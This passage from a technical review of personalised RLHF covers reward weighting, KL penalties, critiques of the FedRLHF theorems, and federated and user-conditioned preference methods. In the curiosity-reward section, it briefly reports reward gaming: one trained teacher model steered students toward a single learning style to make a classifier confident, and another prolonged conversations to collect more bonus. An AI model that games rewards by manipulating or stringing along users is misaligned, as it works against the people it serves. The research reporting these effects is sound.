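Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also makes no difference to an agent that simply maximises reward, but it can change a language model with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward in the two-user example at λ = 1 lowers user 1's probability of B from 38% to 27%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses policies that choose better actions more often but not always. It finds that potential-based bonuses still leave these policies unchanged at a fixed temperature (the counterpart of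 β), but it doesn't list rescaling among the changes that have no effect.

### A curiosity reward for getting to know the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, used potential-based bonuses to train a model to find out about its user. The model played a teacher, and a second model played a student with one of two learning styles, which the teacher didn't know. A third model, Gemma 7B, read the conversation after each turn and estimated the probability of each style. The teacher's bonus was

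λ × ( probability of the true style after the turn − probability before it )

with λ = 9. The rest of the reward came at the end of the conversation, from a reward model that took no account of learning style. (Wan and colleagues call the curiosity bonus "intrinsic", the word Fan and colleagues use for the common reward.)

If the classifier starts at 50%, the bonuses can total at most 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 over a conversation of any length. Wan and colleagues also tried a bonus that rewarded accuracy at every turn, measured from the 50% starting point. This bonus could reach 4.5 per turn, and the teacher learned to prolong conversations.

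Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each trained teacher with one trained without any bonus:

| Bonus | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in the logarithm of accuracy | 74% | 58% |
| Accuracy at every turn | 63% | 41% |

All three teachers personalised more. Wan and colleagues say their methods generally don't hurt the conversation much, but two of the three lost about 60% of the quality comparisons. Those comparisons may favour the teacher with no bonus, because its reward model was trained on labels made with the same instructions the quality judge received.

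Wan and colleagues cite an extension of the 1999 theorem to argue that their bonus makes the best policy easier to learn without changing it. This is doubtful for short conversations. The bonuses add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, and the final accuracy depends on what the teacher asked. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to set the final potential to the same value for every conversation, which would cancel whatever bonus the teacher had accumulated. In an endless conversation, discounting would shrink the final term to zero, but these conversations last only a few turns. So the bonus probably does reward the teacher for knowing its student, and some of the gain in personalisation may come from that rather than from faster learning.

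The effect also depends on what the bonus rewards. In another version, the teacher got a larger bonus when the classifier became more certain, whether or not it was right. This teacher did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, a student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on work. Wan and colleagues think the teacher was steering students towards one type to make the classifier confident.

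### Weights in other places

Some systems use a convex mix, in which the two weights add up to 1:

R_k = w × H_k + (1 − w) × R⁰

This form is equivalent to the additive form with λ = w/(1 − w) and a KL penalty of β/(1 − w) instead of β, because it also shrinks the common reward. In the two-user example, w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 with twice the penalty. Users get their preferred response 62% of the time and the average common reward is 0.279. Both are lower than in the additive form at λ = 1, because the policy stays closer to the reference model's 50/50 choice. Halving β in the weighted form would make the two identical.

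The convex mix and the additive form differ most at w = 1, where the convex mix drops the common reward. Even then, users get their preferred response only 73% of the time. The additive form keeps the common reward and reaches 87% at λ = 2. Fan and colleagues state their theory in the additive form but use a convex mix in one experiment. They give each of five clients a different weight, from 0.1 to 0.9, which corresponds to λ from 0.11 to 9.

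A weight can also go on the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Li and colleagues use

loss = α × (loss when the model knows the user) + (1 − α) × (loss when it sees a generic user)

Both parts of the loss use the same comparisons. In the generic part, a placeholder replaces the user's identity, so the model learns what to write for users who weren't in the training data. α therefore sets the balance between training for known users and training for unknown ones. The loss has no separate common reward for α to weigh against a user's preferences.

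They tested α on summaries of Reddit posts that ten annotators had compared, but replaced the annotators' choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the ten known annotators | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy for new annotators | 55.3% | 54.9% |

Dropping the generic part raised accuracy for known users by 2.5 points. Final accuracy for new users was about the same, but it varied widely during training, so a developer who stopped training at the wrong time could have released a model that was much worse for them.

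In the same experiment, which had no common reward, the trained model wrote nothing for the three annotators who always chose the shorter summary. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since an empty summary is the shortest possible, and note that the training data contained no empty summaries. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. A common reward for covering the main points could prevent this problem, but changing α would not reliably do so.

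### Putting users on the same scale

λ multiplies whatever numbers the feedback arrives in. Suppose user 2 in the original example starts to score responses on a scale five times as wide, so that B beats A by 5 points. Under a shared policy with λ = 1, the average feedback now favours B by (5 − 1)/2 = 2. The probability of B rises from 62% to 92%, although neither user has changed their mind. A user who gives more extreme scores in effect has a larger λ.

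Standardising the scores is the obvious remedy, but it can also remove the weight's gradual effect. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward has the group average subtracted and is then divided by the spread. If the group contains only A and B, the one with the higher reward always ends up at +1 and the other at −1. For user 1, a λ of 0.6 then pushes the model towards A as hard as a λ of 2 does, and any λ below 0.5 pushes it towards B, so λ affects only which response is favoured. With more responses in the group, λ keeps some gradual effect because it changes how their rewards are spaced.

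Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep a running average and spread of past rewards for each group of users with similar tastes. They compare the reward for each new response with its group's past rewards. A moderate score can then count as a success for users who are hard to please, and a big difference between two responses still counts for more than a small one. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% on a task of choosing a user's next film from four candidates. The gain is small, and the method requires information about which group each user belongs to during training.

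Zhang, Li and colleagues keep such a record for each user, but only for the personal part of the reward. They standardise general task quality separately and add the two parts with fixed weights. Their agents scored 0.771 overall on a test of personal assistants, compared with 0.725 without the individual records and 0.723 under ordinary GRPO.

Removing only the personal part of the reward lowered the agents' personalisation score from 4.23 to 3.75, and removing only the general part lowered it almost as much, to 3.77. So on these tasks the general part also helped personalisation, perhaps because a badly planned trip can't suit the traveller.

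### Who should set the weight?

When λ is the same for every user, a point of approval offsets the same loss in common reward for each of them. But the actual loss differs between users, and in the two-user example all of it comes from user 1.

A developer could therefore give each user their own λ, but neither part of the reward can define which values are best. Tuning the weights to maximise common reward gives user 1 λ = 0 and user 2 the largest λ available. With weights of 0 and 2, average common reward is 0.387, compared with 0.311 without personalisation, but only because the system personalises just for the user who already agreed with it. Tuning the weights to maximise approval gives both users the largest λ available, and the common reward stops mattering.

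Recent methods that learn weights avoid this problem because they use the weights for a different purpose. They describe a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards, for qualities such as brevity or formality, and estimate the weights from the user's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed 10 choices per user, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

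These weights show how a user trades one quality against another. If one of the base rewards is accuracy, a user who often picks charming but wrong answers will get a low weight on accuracy. That may be acceptable for a poem, but a developer who wants the common reward to protect other people can't let the user's choices set its weight.

An estimate of a user's preferences based on only a few choices can be far off. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, start by assuming that every base reward is equally important and update this assumption after each choice. They average the weightings that remain plausible and use the result to blend models that each specialise in one reward. A user with no history gets an equal blend, which changes only as the user makes choices. In effect, the personalisation weight grows with the amount of feedback.

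After 100 choices from each simulated user, the blended models beat the equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. In most of these tests, the same language model supplied the user's choices and judged the results, so real users might notice less of a difference. A simpler estimate, which picks the single weighting that best fits the choices, often produced answers the simulated users liked more, but its weights varied more from one sample of choices to another. Even perfect weights wouldn't guarantee the best model, because a blend of specialists isn't the same as a model trained on the blended reward.

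Other methods use information from other users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a starting set of weights from many users and adjusts it with a few examples from each new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible preferences for each user. During training, a comparison counts for less when the base rewards that matter to that user give conflicting results for it.

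### Changing the weight during training

A developer could also vary λ during training, for example by teaching the common standard first and adding personal feedback later. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from work unrelated to personalisation.

*JudgePanel* (2026) trains a model to judge answers and sets a target for each part of the reward. It raises the weight of any part that is behind its target and lowers the weight of any part that is ahead, which worked better than fixed weights. But *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026) reports the opposite for a system that schedules satellite links. Nearly constant weights achieved 342 megabits per second, while weights tuned to each situation achieved 103, with very large differences between runs. The training method has to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to, and those estimates go out of date whenever the weights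 change.

Giving a quality a larger fixed weight in the reward doesn't always improve it either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions of processes into formal models. A version with 60% of the reward on correct syntax scored 0.662 for syntax, compared with 0.926 for the version without special weights. Every weighted version of Qwen, one of the language models tested, drifted towards the same quality and got worse at syntax, whichever quality had the most weight.

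The formula for the best policy can't predict such results, because it describes where perfect training would end. To find out what λ does in a real system, a developer has to train at several fixed values and measure common reward and user satisfaction separately at each.

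## Must global performance fall as personalisation rises?

In the two-user example, the average common reward of the users' policies fell as the personalisation weight λ rose. Fan and colleagues present this trade-off as a general theorem about FedRLHF, their system for training individual and shared policies together. But they prove only a limit on how much the two kinds of policy can differ in common reward. That limit doesn't imply that more personalisation lowers global performance, and their experiments don't test whether it does.

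### How FedRLHF trains

FedRLHF uses federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sending their data to a central server. It is meant for fields like healthcare, where privacy law may stop a developer from pooling patients' data and feedback. Each participant, or client, can be one person's device or a whole organisation. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current shared policy to every client.
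2. Each client makes a copy, its individual policy, which responds to local prompts.
3. The client collects its user's feedback on the responses and calculates the reward, R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k.
4. The client adjusts its copy to earn more reward, and repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, τ.
5. Each client sends the server the total change in its copy's weights.
6. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared policy.

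Step 6 is federated averaging. If training on Ana's device raises one of the model's weights by 0.3 and training on Dev's lowers it by 0.1, the server raises that weight by 0.1.

An attacker may still infer something about users' prompts and feedback from the weight changes. For applications that need a formal privacy guarantee, Fan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy, which uses random noise to obscure each client's contribution.

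### The convergence theorem

Before turning to the trade-off, Fan and colleagues ask how close the shared policy gets to the best one. They measure this by J, the average total reward across clients, which includes the weighted feedback. After T rounds with K clients, their limit is

expected shortfall in J ≤ (L/μT) × (shortfall at the start) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) × λH_max

L and μ describe the shape of J, G and σ are bounds on the size and noise of the clients' updates, and H_max is the largest possible feedback. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients. The third shrinks with neither, and it grows with λ. The paper treats it as a cost of personalisation, because the larger it is, the smaller the other two errors must be to keep the total within a given limit.

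But the third term doesn't come from any analysis of the feedback. The appendix calculates the least that one round must improve J, then subtracts λH_max to account for human feedback. The limit still holds, because a guaranteed minimum stays true when it is lowered. But no step shows that feedback slows training, and J already includes the feedback, so a policy that learns from it is moving towards the goal.

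The proof also neglects how far the clients drift apart during local training. This is reasonable only if the learning rate η is small, but the theorem sets η = 1/(Lτ). If g is the size of the gradient of J, the proof's term for progress in one round is g²/L, and its limit on the harm from drift is g × √(G² + σ²)/L. Since g can't exceed G, the possible harm is at least as large as the progress, so the proof as written doesn't establish the theorem's limit.

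### The trade-off theorem

Fan and colleagues define global performance as the average common reward that the shared policy earns across all clients. If P_k is client k's personalisation score, the theorem states

common reward of the shared policy ≥ average common reward of the individual policies − C × (average of √P_k)

with C = 2√2 × (R_max + λH_max) / (1 − γ)². Here R_max is the largest possible common reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor. The proof has five steps. In what follows, R stands for the sum R_max + λH_max.

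1. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the exact gap in reward between two policies. The advantage of a response is how much more reward it leads to than the shared policy would earn on average from the same point. The gap equals the average advantage of the individual policy's responses, divided by 1 − γ.
2. No advantage can be larger than 2R/(1 − γ). The average advantage at any point in a conversation is therefore at most 4R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses.
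3. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For example, a 75/25 policy and a 50/50 policy have a total variation distance of 0.25 and a KL divergence of 0.13, which gives a limit of 0.256.
4. The personalisation score averages KL divergence over a fixed distribution of situations, but step 1 needs the average over situations the individual policy actually reaches. If the individual policy reaches no situation more than twice as often as the fixed distribution does, the average KL divergence is at most 2P_k.
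5. Combining these steps limits the gap for each client, and averaging over clients gives the theorem.

Policies that behave alike earn similar common reward. When the personalisation score rises, the guarantee gets weaker, but actual performance may not change.

The inequality also runs in an unhelpful direction. It limits how much worse the shared policy can be than the individual ones, whereas the usual worry is that individual policies do worse by the common standard. (The same steps limit that gap too.)

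The two-user example shows that the theorem implies little about whether global performance actually falls. Suppose the developer trains the shared policy on the average of both users' rewards, and each user also has a policy that maximises their own reward.

| λ | Average personalisation score | Common reward, shared policy | Common reward, individual policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
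| 1 | 0.106 | 0.311 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.277 |

The third column shows global performance as the theorem defines it, which stays the same because the two users' feedback cancels out. The individual policies lose common reward, but the theorem sets no minimum on that loss. At λ = 2, it guarantees only that the shared policy earns at least −3.7. Every policy in this example meets that bound, because none can earn less than 0.

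This measure of global performance excludes users' satisfaction. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the chance that a user of an individual policy gets their preferred response rises from 50% to 87%, and none of that gain appears in the theorem. A developer could reasonably accept a loss of 0.034 in common reward for that gain, but would have to weigh the two separately.

### How tight is the limit?

Fan and colleagues assume the factor of two in step 4, arguing that it is reasonable because the server regularly synchronises the policies. However, small changes in a policy can add up over a long conversation. If religion comes up in 2% of conversations under the fixed distribution and in 20% under one user's policy, the ratio is ten, and C would have to be about 2.2 times as large.

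There also seems to be a slip in the algebra. Steps 3 and 4 give √(½ × 2P_k), which is √P_k, but the appendix has √(P_k/2). Once corrected, the proof gives C = 4R/(1 − γ)². The published constant still holds if step 2 is tightened to use the gap between the highest and lowest advantage, which lowers C to 2R/(1 − γ)². This still depends on the assumption about situations.

Including λ in C is harder to justify. The theorem compares only common reward, so R_max alone would be enough in step 2. Adding λH_max weakens the guarantee as λ rises, even if neither policy changes.

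The limit is almost useless for long conversations. If λH_max is left out, R is just R_max. The discounted total common reward always lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so any two policies differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ). The theorem adds something only if its limit is smaller than that. With C = 4R/(1 − γ)² and equal scores for all clients, this requires √P_k < (1 − γ)/2.

At γ = 0.99, the personalisation score must be below 0.000025 for the limit to be informative. A policy that raised the probability of one of two responses from 50% to 50.4% would exceed that threshold. The tighter version of step 2 raises the threshold to 0.0001, which makes little practical difference. The theorem is more useful when each conversation is a single answer. Then γ is 0, the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, and the limit is informative for scores up to 0.5.

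### How fast do the score and the loss grow with λ?

In a second theorem in the same paper, Fan and colleagues state that as λ increases, the average personalisation score rises at a rate of O(λ²), global performance falls at O(λ), and the number of samples needed for training rises at O(λ). O(λ²) means "grows no faster than some multiple of λ²", so these rates are also upper limits.

The proof for the personalisation score covers one update based on user feedback. The update moves the policy's weights by an amount proportional to λ, and the KL divergence is at most proportional to the square of that movement. In the two-user example, the score grows roughly as λ² at first but can never exceed 0.72, because a user's policy cannot go further than always writing that user's favourite.

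The rate for global performance comes from putting the first result into the trade-off theorem. The square root of λ² is λ, so the amount subtracted would grow no faster than λ if C were fixed. But C also contains λ, so the rate is wrong, and for large λ the amount subtracted can grow as λ². This lowers the guaranteed minimum, but performance itself may not fall.

The rate for samples has a different problem. The proof adds a term containing λ to the formula for the number of samples, but the earlier theorem it cites has no such term. That theorem only requires λH_max to be small enough, and this requirement comes from the penalty subtracted by hand.

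### When common reward falls and when it rises

For single answers trained with a KL penalty, we can calculate the effect of λ exactly. Using the formula for the best policy, a small increase in λ changes the common reward of user k's policy at the rate

(1/β) × Cov(R⁰, H_k)

Cov is the covariance across the responses that the policy currently generates. It is positive when the responses this user likes tend to get a high common reward, and negative when they tend to get a low one. Average common reward therefore rises with λ if the covariance, averaged over users, is positive.

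If both users in the two-user example preferred B, for instance, raising λ from 0 to 1 would increase the average common reward from 0.311 to 0.409. This is possible because the KL penalty keeps the λ = 0 policy below the maximum common reward. Without the penalty, perfect training on common reward alone would reach that maximum, and no feedback could improve on it.

With opposed users, the covariances at λ = 0 are −0.12 and +0.12, which average to zero. Common reward therefore falls gradually at first, roughly in proportion to λ².

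Personalisation must lower one quantity, common reward minus the KL penalty, because the λ = 0 policy uniquely maximises it. By the regret formula, the loss is exactly β times the KL divergence from the λ = 0 policy. In the two-user example at λ = 2, the average loss is 0.326, the same as the personalisation score. Only about a tenth of this loss is lower common reward, and the rest is the extra penalty for moving further from the reference model.

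How much that penalty matters depends on why the developer wants to stay near the reference model. If staying near it protects against errors in the reward model or preserves abilities that the common reward doesn't measure, moving away could do real damage. A formula can't show whether it does, so someone has to measure the effect.

### What the FedRLHF experiments measured

In the first experiment in the FedRLHF paper, Fan and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a language model to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. They picked ten random users from MovieLens, a public dataset with 100,836 ratings, and made each one a client.

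A program simulated the users' feedback. It added random noise to each user's real rating, then marked the model's prediction as too high, too low or about right (within half a star). It also corrected the model when the model put a pair of films in the wrong order.

Over five rounds, global accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%, averaged over five runs. Individual clients ended between 55.5% and 75.3%. The appendix describes the global figure as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but such an average can't exceed the highest client's 75.3%. Either one of the figures was calculated differently or the clients' weights changed between runs.

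The rank correlations, the authors' proxy for personalisation, also tended to rise, ending between 0.06 and 0.61. So personalisation and global accuracy improved together, as we would expect from a model that was still learning the task. A run with 50 users showed similar trends. λ didn't vary in these experiments, so we can't tell from them how a larger personal weight affects accuracy.

The second experiment used GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews. Five clients each received about 10,000 IMDb reviews. The common reward was fluency, based on the probability the model assigned to its own text, and a sentiment classifier supplied feedback in place of people. The clients' weights on sentiment were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining weight went to fluency. The researchers tracked each client's rewards on 30 fixed prompts.

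The average combined reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. The client with a weight of 0.9 had the largest rise in sentiment reward and a noticeable drop in fluency reward. For the client with a weight of 0.1, fluency reward stayed stable and sentiment reward fluctuated. We would expect these results if the weights work as intended, and they are the closest the paper comes to showing a trade-off.

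These results don't measure the effect of λ on global performance. All five weights appear in the same run, and the server averages the five clients' updates after every round, so each client's weight also affects the others. The clients also have different reviews and prompts, and there was only one random seed. The reported global average mixes fluency and sentiment in different proportions for each client, so it isn't an average of one common reward. The clients differ in how much sentiment counts, not in which sentiment they want, so there is little real conflict between them.

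A proper test would train the whole system several times with the same clients and a different λ each time. It would report the average common reward and average satisfaction separately, for both the shared policy and the individual policies.

### What happens when a shared model has to fit everyone?

Later federated studies still seem to lack such a test, but several have measured what happens when clients disagree. Some build on FedDPO, which *OpenFedLLM* (2024) introduced. In FedDPO, each client runs direct preference optimisation on its own comparisons, and the server combines the results into one global model, without producing personalised ones.

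Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report in *FedPDPO* that applying DPO directly in this setting severely reduces performance when clients' preference data differ. Their alternative shares part of the model and keeps other parts private to each client. Jiang and Sarkar (2026) report in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* that this alternative improves average accuracy by up to 4.8%.

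Jiang and Sarkar also explain why disagreement interferes with training. They build on *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, whose upper bound on training error includes κ², a measure of how much the clients' gradients differ from their average. With a fixed learning rate, more training rounds can't remove this term.

Their own method gives each client a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that never leaves the device. For a matrix of 589,824 weights, the adapter has only 12,288. The client trains the shared model and the adapter together but sends back only the changes to the shared model. If the adapters absorb what is specific to each client, the clients' updates to the shared model should conflict less. The proof replaces κ² with a measure of the remaining disagreement and adds an error term for adapters that haven't finished training.

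The remaining disagreement is smaller only under certain conditions, such as when the clients' adapters change similar parts of the model. In a test with five clients and 120 comparisons each, κ² fell by 85% to 90% during training, though some of that fall reflects ordinary progress. Accuracy on the training comparisons was about the same as with FedDPO. It is therefore plausible that personal components help the shared part, but there is little evidence yet that users benefit.

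Clearer evidence comes from robot control. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) trains simulated one-legged robots to hop. The robots have the same bodies, but their controls are wired differently. When there were six wirings, a policy with shared lower layers and a personal output layer achieved 3.8 times the return of one averaged policy and 2.6 times that of robots trained alone. With only two wirings, it still achieved 1.4 times the return of the averaged policy.

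Every robot has the same goal here, and personalisation greatly increases the average common reward. Because the robots share that goal, this case can't show what happens when a user's wishes conflict with the common reward.

If the developer must keep a single shared policy, the trade-off is between groups of users. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) consider a system in which the server's model answers survey questions and each group, defined by country or demographics, scores the answers. A model trained on survey data predicts the groups' preferences. Averaging the scores neglects the groups whose preferences the server's model fits worst, while using only the lowest score worsens overall results.

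Their method instead gives more weight to groups that scored low in earlier rounds. With their settings, a group whose past score is 0.2 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. This improved the worst-off group's results by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most configurations overall results stayed higher than when using only the lowest score. Both this study and an earlier comparison of the same approaches, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), used only multiple-choice questions, so neither shows how the method affects ordinary written answers.

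### Comparing shared and conditioned policies

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the trade-off with language models. Half of the simulated clients had only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons.

Each client summarises its user's choices as a short list of numbers. The clients jointly train a reward model that uses this list, and the server then uses the reward model to train one conditioned policy. A simple version of the method pulls every list towards the same default, which makes the lists almost indistinguishable. The full version keeps the two groups' lists distinct by pulling each list towards those of similar clients.

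The shared baseline, FedBiscuit, has the same two stages but doesn't condition on the user. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's answers beat those of a frozen baseline model. The first two columns are for ten clients with Qwen-2 0.5B, a small open model. The last two come from a separate test on clients not used in training.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, new clients | Harmlessness, new clients |
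|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy (FedBiscuit) | 48.9% | 75.1% | 47.6% | 78.4% |
| Conditioned policy, simple version | 62.2% | 84.6% | 49.3% | 75.2% |
| Conditioned policy, full version | 66.5% | 89.2% | 63.2% | 91.2% |

Conditioning on the user raised both win rates, so a developer could improve on the shared policy without giving up either quality. For new clients, the result depended on how well the system had learned to describe users. With the simple version, harmlessness was about 3 points lower than under the shared policy.

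The full version also outscored the shared policy when one group was much larger. With 80% of clients in the helpfulness group, it scored 68% for helpfulness and 87% for harmlessness, compared with 51% and 70% for the shared policy.

If the judge assessed each group's answers only on the quality that group wanted, answers for the helpfulness group could have become more harmful without lowering either average. The study compares policies with and without information about the user, so it can't show whether the gains would continue as the weight on personal feedback increased.

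### A poor shared model can be a good starting point

In FedRLHF, the shared policy is also the starting point for the next round of local training. Its performance before that training can be a poor predictor of the performance users get afterwards. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, using reward models for 40 simulated users in four groups. Two groups wanted elementary explanations and two wanted PhD-level ones, and within each pair one group wanted humour and the other didn't.

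The researchers measured average accuracy before and after ten steps of training on each user's own comparisons.

| Starting model | Before | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Federated average, equal groups | 50.4% | 93.5% |
| One model trained on everyone's pooled data, equal groups | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| A separate model for each group, equal groups | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Federated average, unequal groups | 61.8% | 61.8% |
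| Federated average, unequal groups sampled equally | 55.0% | 92.4% |

With equal groups, the federated model began no better than chance but overtook the models trained for each group. Kim and colleagues explain that all the users need a model that can recognise humour and difficulty, and they differ only in which side they prefer. Averaging the clients' models keeps what they have in common, while the opposed preferences largely cancel. The averaged model can detect the relevant differences without strongly preferring either side, so a few steps are enough to adapt it.

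When three quarters of the users wanted elementary explanations, the federated model was more accurate at the start but almost useless as a basis for quick adaptation, because it had learned the majority's preference too strongly for ten steps of adaptation to reverse. Sampling the groups equally lowered the starting accuracy by 7 points but raised the accuracy after ten steps by 31 points. A developer who compared the two shared models by their average accuracy before adaptation would have picked the one that adapted worse.

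Unequal groups mostly slowed training. After 400 rounds of federated training instead of 200, the ordinary federated model also adapted well, reaching 90.6% after ten steps.

The benefits were much smaller for real people. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with 34 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. After 240 steps of personal training, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 63.0% with the ordinary federated model, and from 60.6% to 64.4% with a version that tries to discover groups and sample them equally. Accuracy varied between annotators by much more than these gains, and the results come from a single random seed.

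Local training can also damage general ability, the third sense of global performance. Kim's dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (2026), found that in image classification, a method for fitting the model more closely to each client's data could make the global model forget categories that the client had never seen. Kim reduced the forgetting and preserved the better local fit by training each client to keep its internal representations of images close to the global model's. A language model trained on one person's feedback could also forget in this way, but its accuracy on that person's comparisons wouldn't reveal it.

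## Can one model answer each user differently?

A developer can avoid training a separate policy for each person, because a conditioned policy can in principle give each user exactly the answers that an individual policy would. If J_k is again user k's average reward minus the KL penalty, the developer wants to

maximise the sum over users of J_k( π(· | ·, k) )

The term for user k depends only on the answers that user k gets, so the developer can maximise each term without lowering the others. With a shared policy, every term depends on the same answers, so raising one user's term can lower another's.

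In the earlier two-user example, a conditioned policy with λ = 2 would match the individual policies. Users would get their preferred response 87% of the time, up from 50% under the shared policy, and the average common reward would fall from 0.311 to 0.277. Conditioning therefore removes the conflict between the two users, but not the conflict between user 1's preferences and the common reward.

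The remaining problems are practical. The system has to learn what each user wants, one set of weights has to support many ways of answering, and the extra information about users takes computing time to collect and use.

### Describing the user in words

One way to condition a model is to give it a written description of the user. PLUS, a method from Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trains a language model to write that description for a reward model to use:

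1. The summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a short summary z.
2. The reward model scores two responses that the user has compared, with z in its prompt.
3. The summariser earns log σ( r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z) ), which is higher when the reward model predicts the user's choice more confidently.
4. The reward model trains on the same comparisons and summaries, and the cycle repeats.

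The summariser's reward is −0.69 if the two responses score the same and −0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher. Nobody has to decide in advance what a good summary contains. In one test, half the simulated users wanted to talk about cats and half about dogs. For one user, an untrained summariser wrote that they liked short, factual information, while a trained one wrote that they wanted to hear about cats.

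Nam and colleagues also simulated users who judge answers by different qualities. In the first test, each user cared about either helpfulness or honesty. In the second, users cared about different subsets of four qualities. The figures show how often a small reward model correctly predicted the user's choice.

| Information about the user | Two qualities | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 53.5% |
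| The user's past choices | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The PLUS summaries worked as well as a true description when there were two qualities, and closed about half the gap when there were four. GPT-4o, used as an untrained summariser with a larger reward model, scored only 59.3% and 60.8%. This suggests that training the summariser mattered more than its size, at least in the first test.

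The gain was much smaller with real people. After training on data from 1,000 PRISM participants, PLUS predicted their choices in a new conversation 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a reward model with no user information. PLUS and the other personalised reward models predicted poorly for participants outside the training data.

Nam and colleagues then gave the summaries to GPT-4o, which needed no further training to use them. For 308 new participants, its answers with the summaries beat its default answers 72% of the time, as judged by a reward model that had been given the participants' survey answers. The participants didn't rate any of the new answers themselves, so this is weak evidence that they would have liked them. Users can read and correct a written summary, which is a clear advantage over a list of numbers.

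### Adapting from a few choices

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train the policy directly. They put several of a user's past choices in the prompt, add a new question, and train the model to favour the response this user preferred. Repeating this across many users teaches the model to adapt to a new person from a few examples. However, N choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256.

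Their main version uses a relative of DPO called IPO. Let h be how much training has increased the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same increase for the rejected one. Then

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

DPO always gains something from making h larger, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalises overshooting it.

This kind of training needs choices from many people, which are hard to collect, so Singh and colleagues simulated over a million choices. For their largest test, they wrote 1,500 short biographies and had a language model choose responses for each person. When a biography was too vague to settle a choice, they picked a response at random and added a detail to the biography that would explain it. This cut the randomness in the choices from roughly that of a 66/34 split to that of a 97/3 split. The simulated users are more consistent than real people, who in the small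 repeat study described earlier seemed to pick even a "much better" response only about 85% of the time.

A language model judged each method's answers against those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user before answering | 90.3% |
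| Original model with the true biography in the prompt | 90.9% |

Ordinary IPO training, which seems to have used no information about the user, accounts for about two thirds of FSPO's gain over the original model. This affects how to interpret the test with real people.

In that test, 50 people recruited online first made some choices for the model to learn from, then compared pairs of answers to 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time. But neither of those models had been through ordinary preference training on the simulated choices, as the plain IPO model had, so we can't tell how much of the preference for FSPO came from its adapting to each person. Showing each person some answers written for a different participant would help to settle this. The questions were about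 things like hobbies and travel, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values.

### Describing the user with a few numbers

A system can also represent a user by a few coefficients, as in the method from Shenfeld and colleagues mentioned earlier, which is called PReF. The user's reward is a weighted sum of shared base functions:

r(x, y) = c₁ × φ₁(x, y) + c₂ × φ₂(x, y) + …

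Suppose one base function scores brevity and another scores the use of examples, each from 0 to 1. A new user, Eva, compares four pairs of responses that differ only in brevity and picks the brief one three times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, her coefficient for brevity is log(3/1) = 1.10. She then compares five pairs in which the only difference is that one response contains an example, and she picks that response four times. Her coefficient for examples is log(4/1) = 1.39.

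These two numbers predict choices she has never made:

| Response | Brevity | Example | Eva's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
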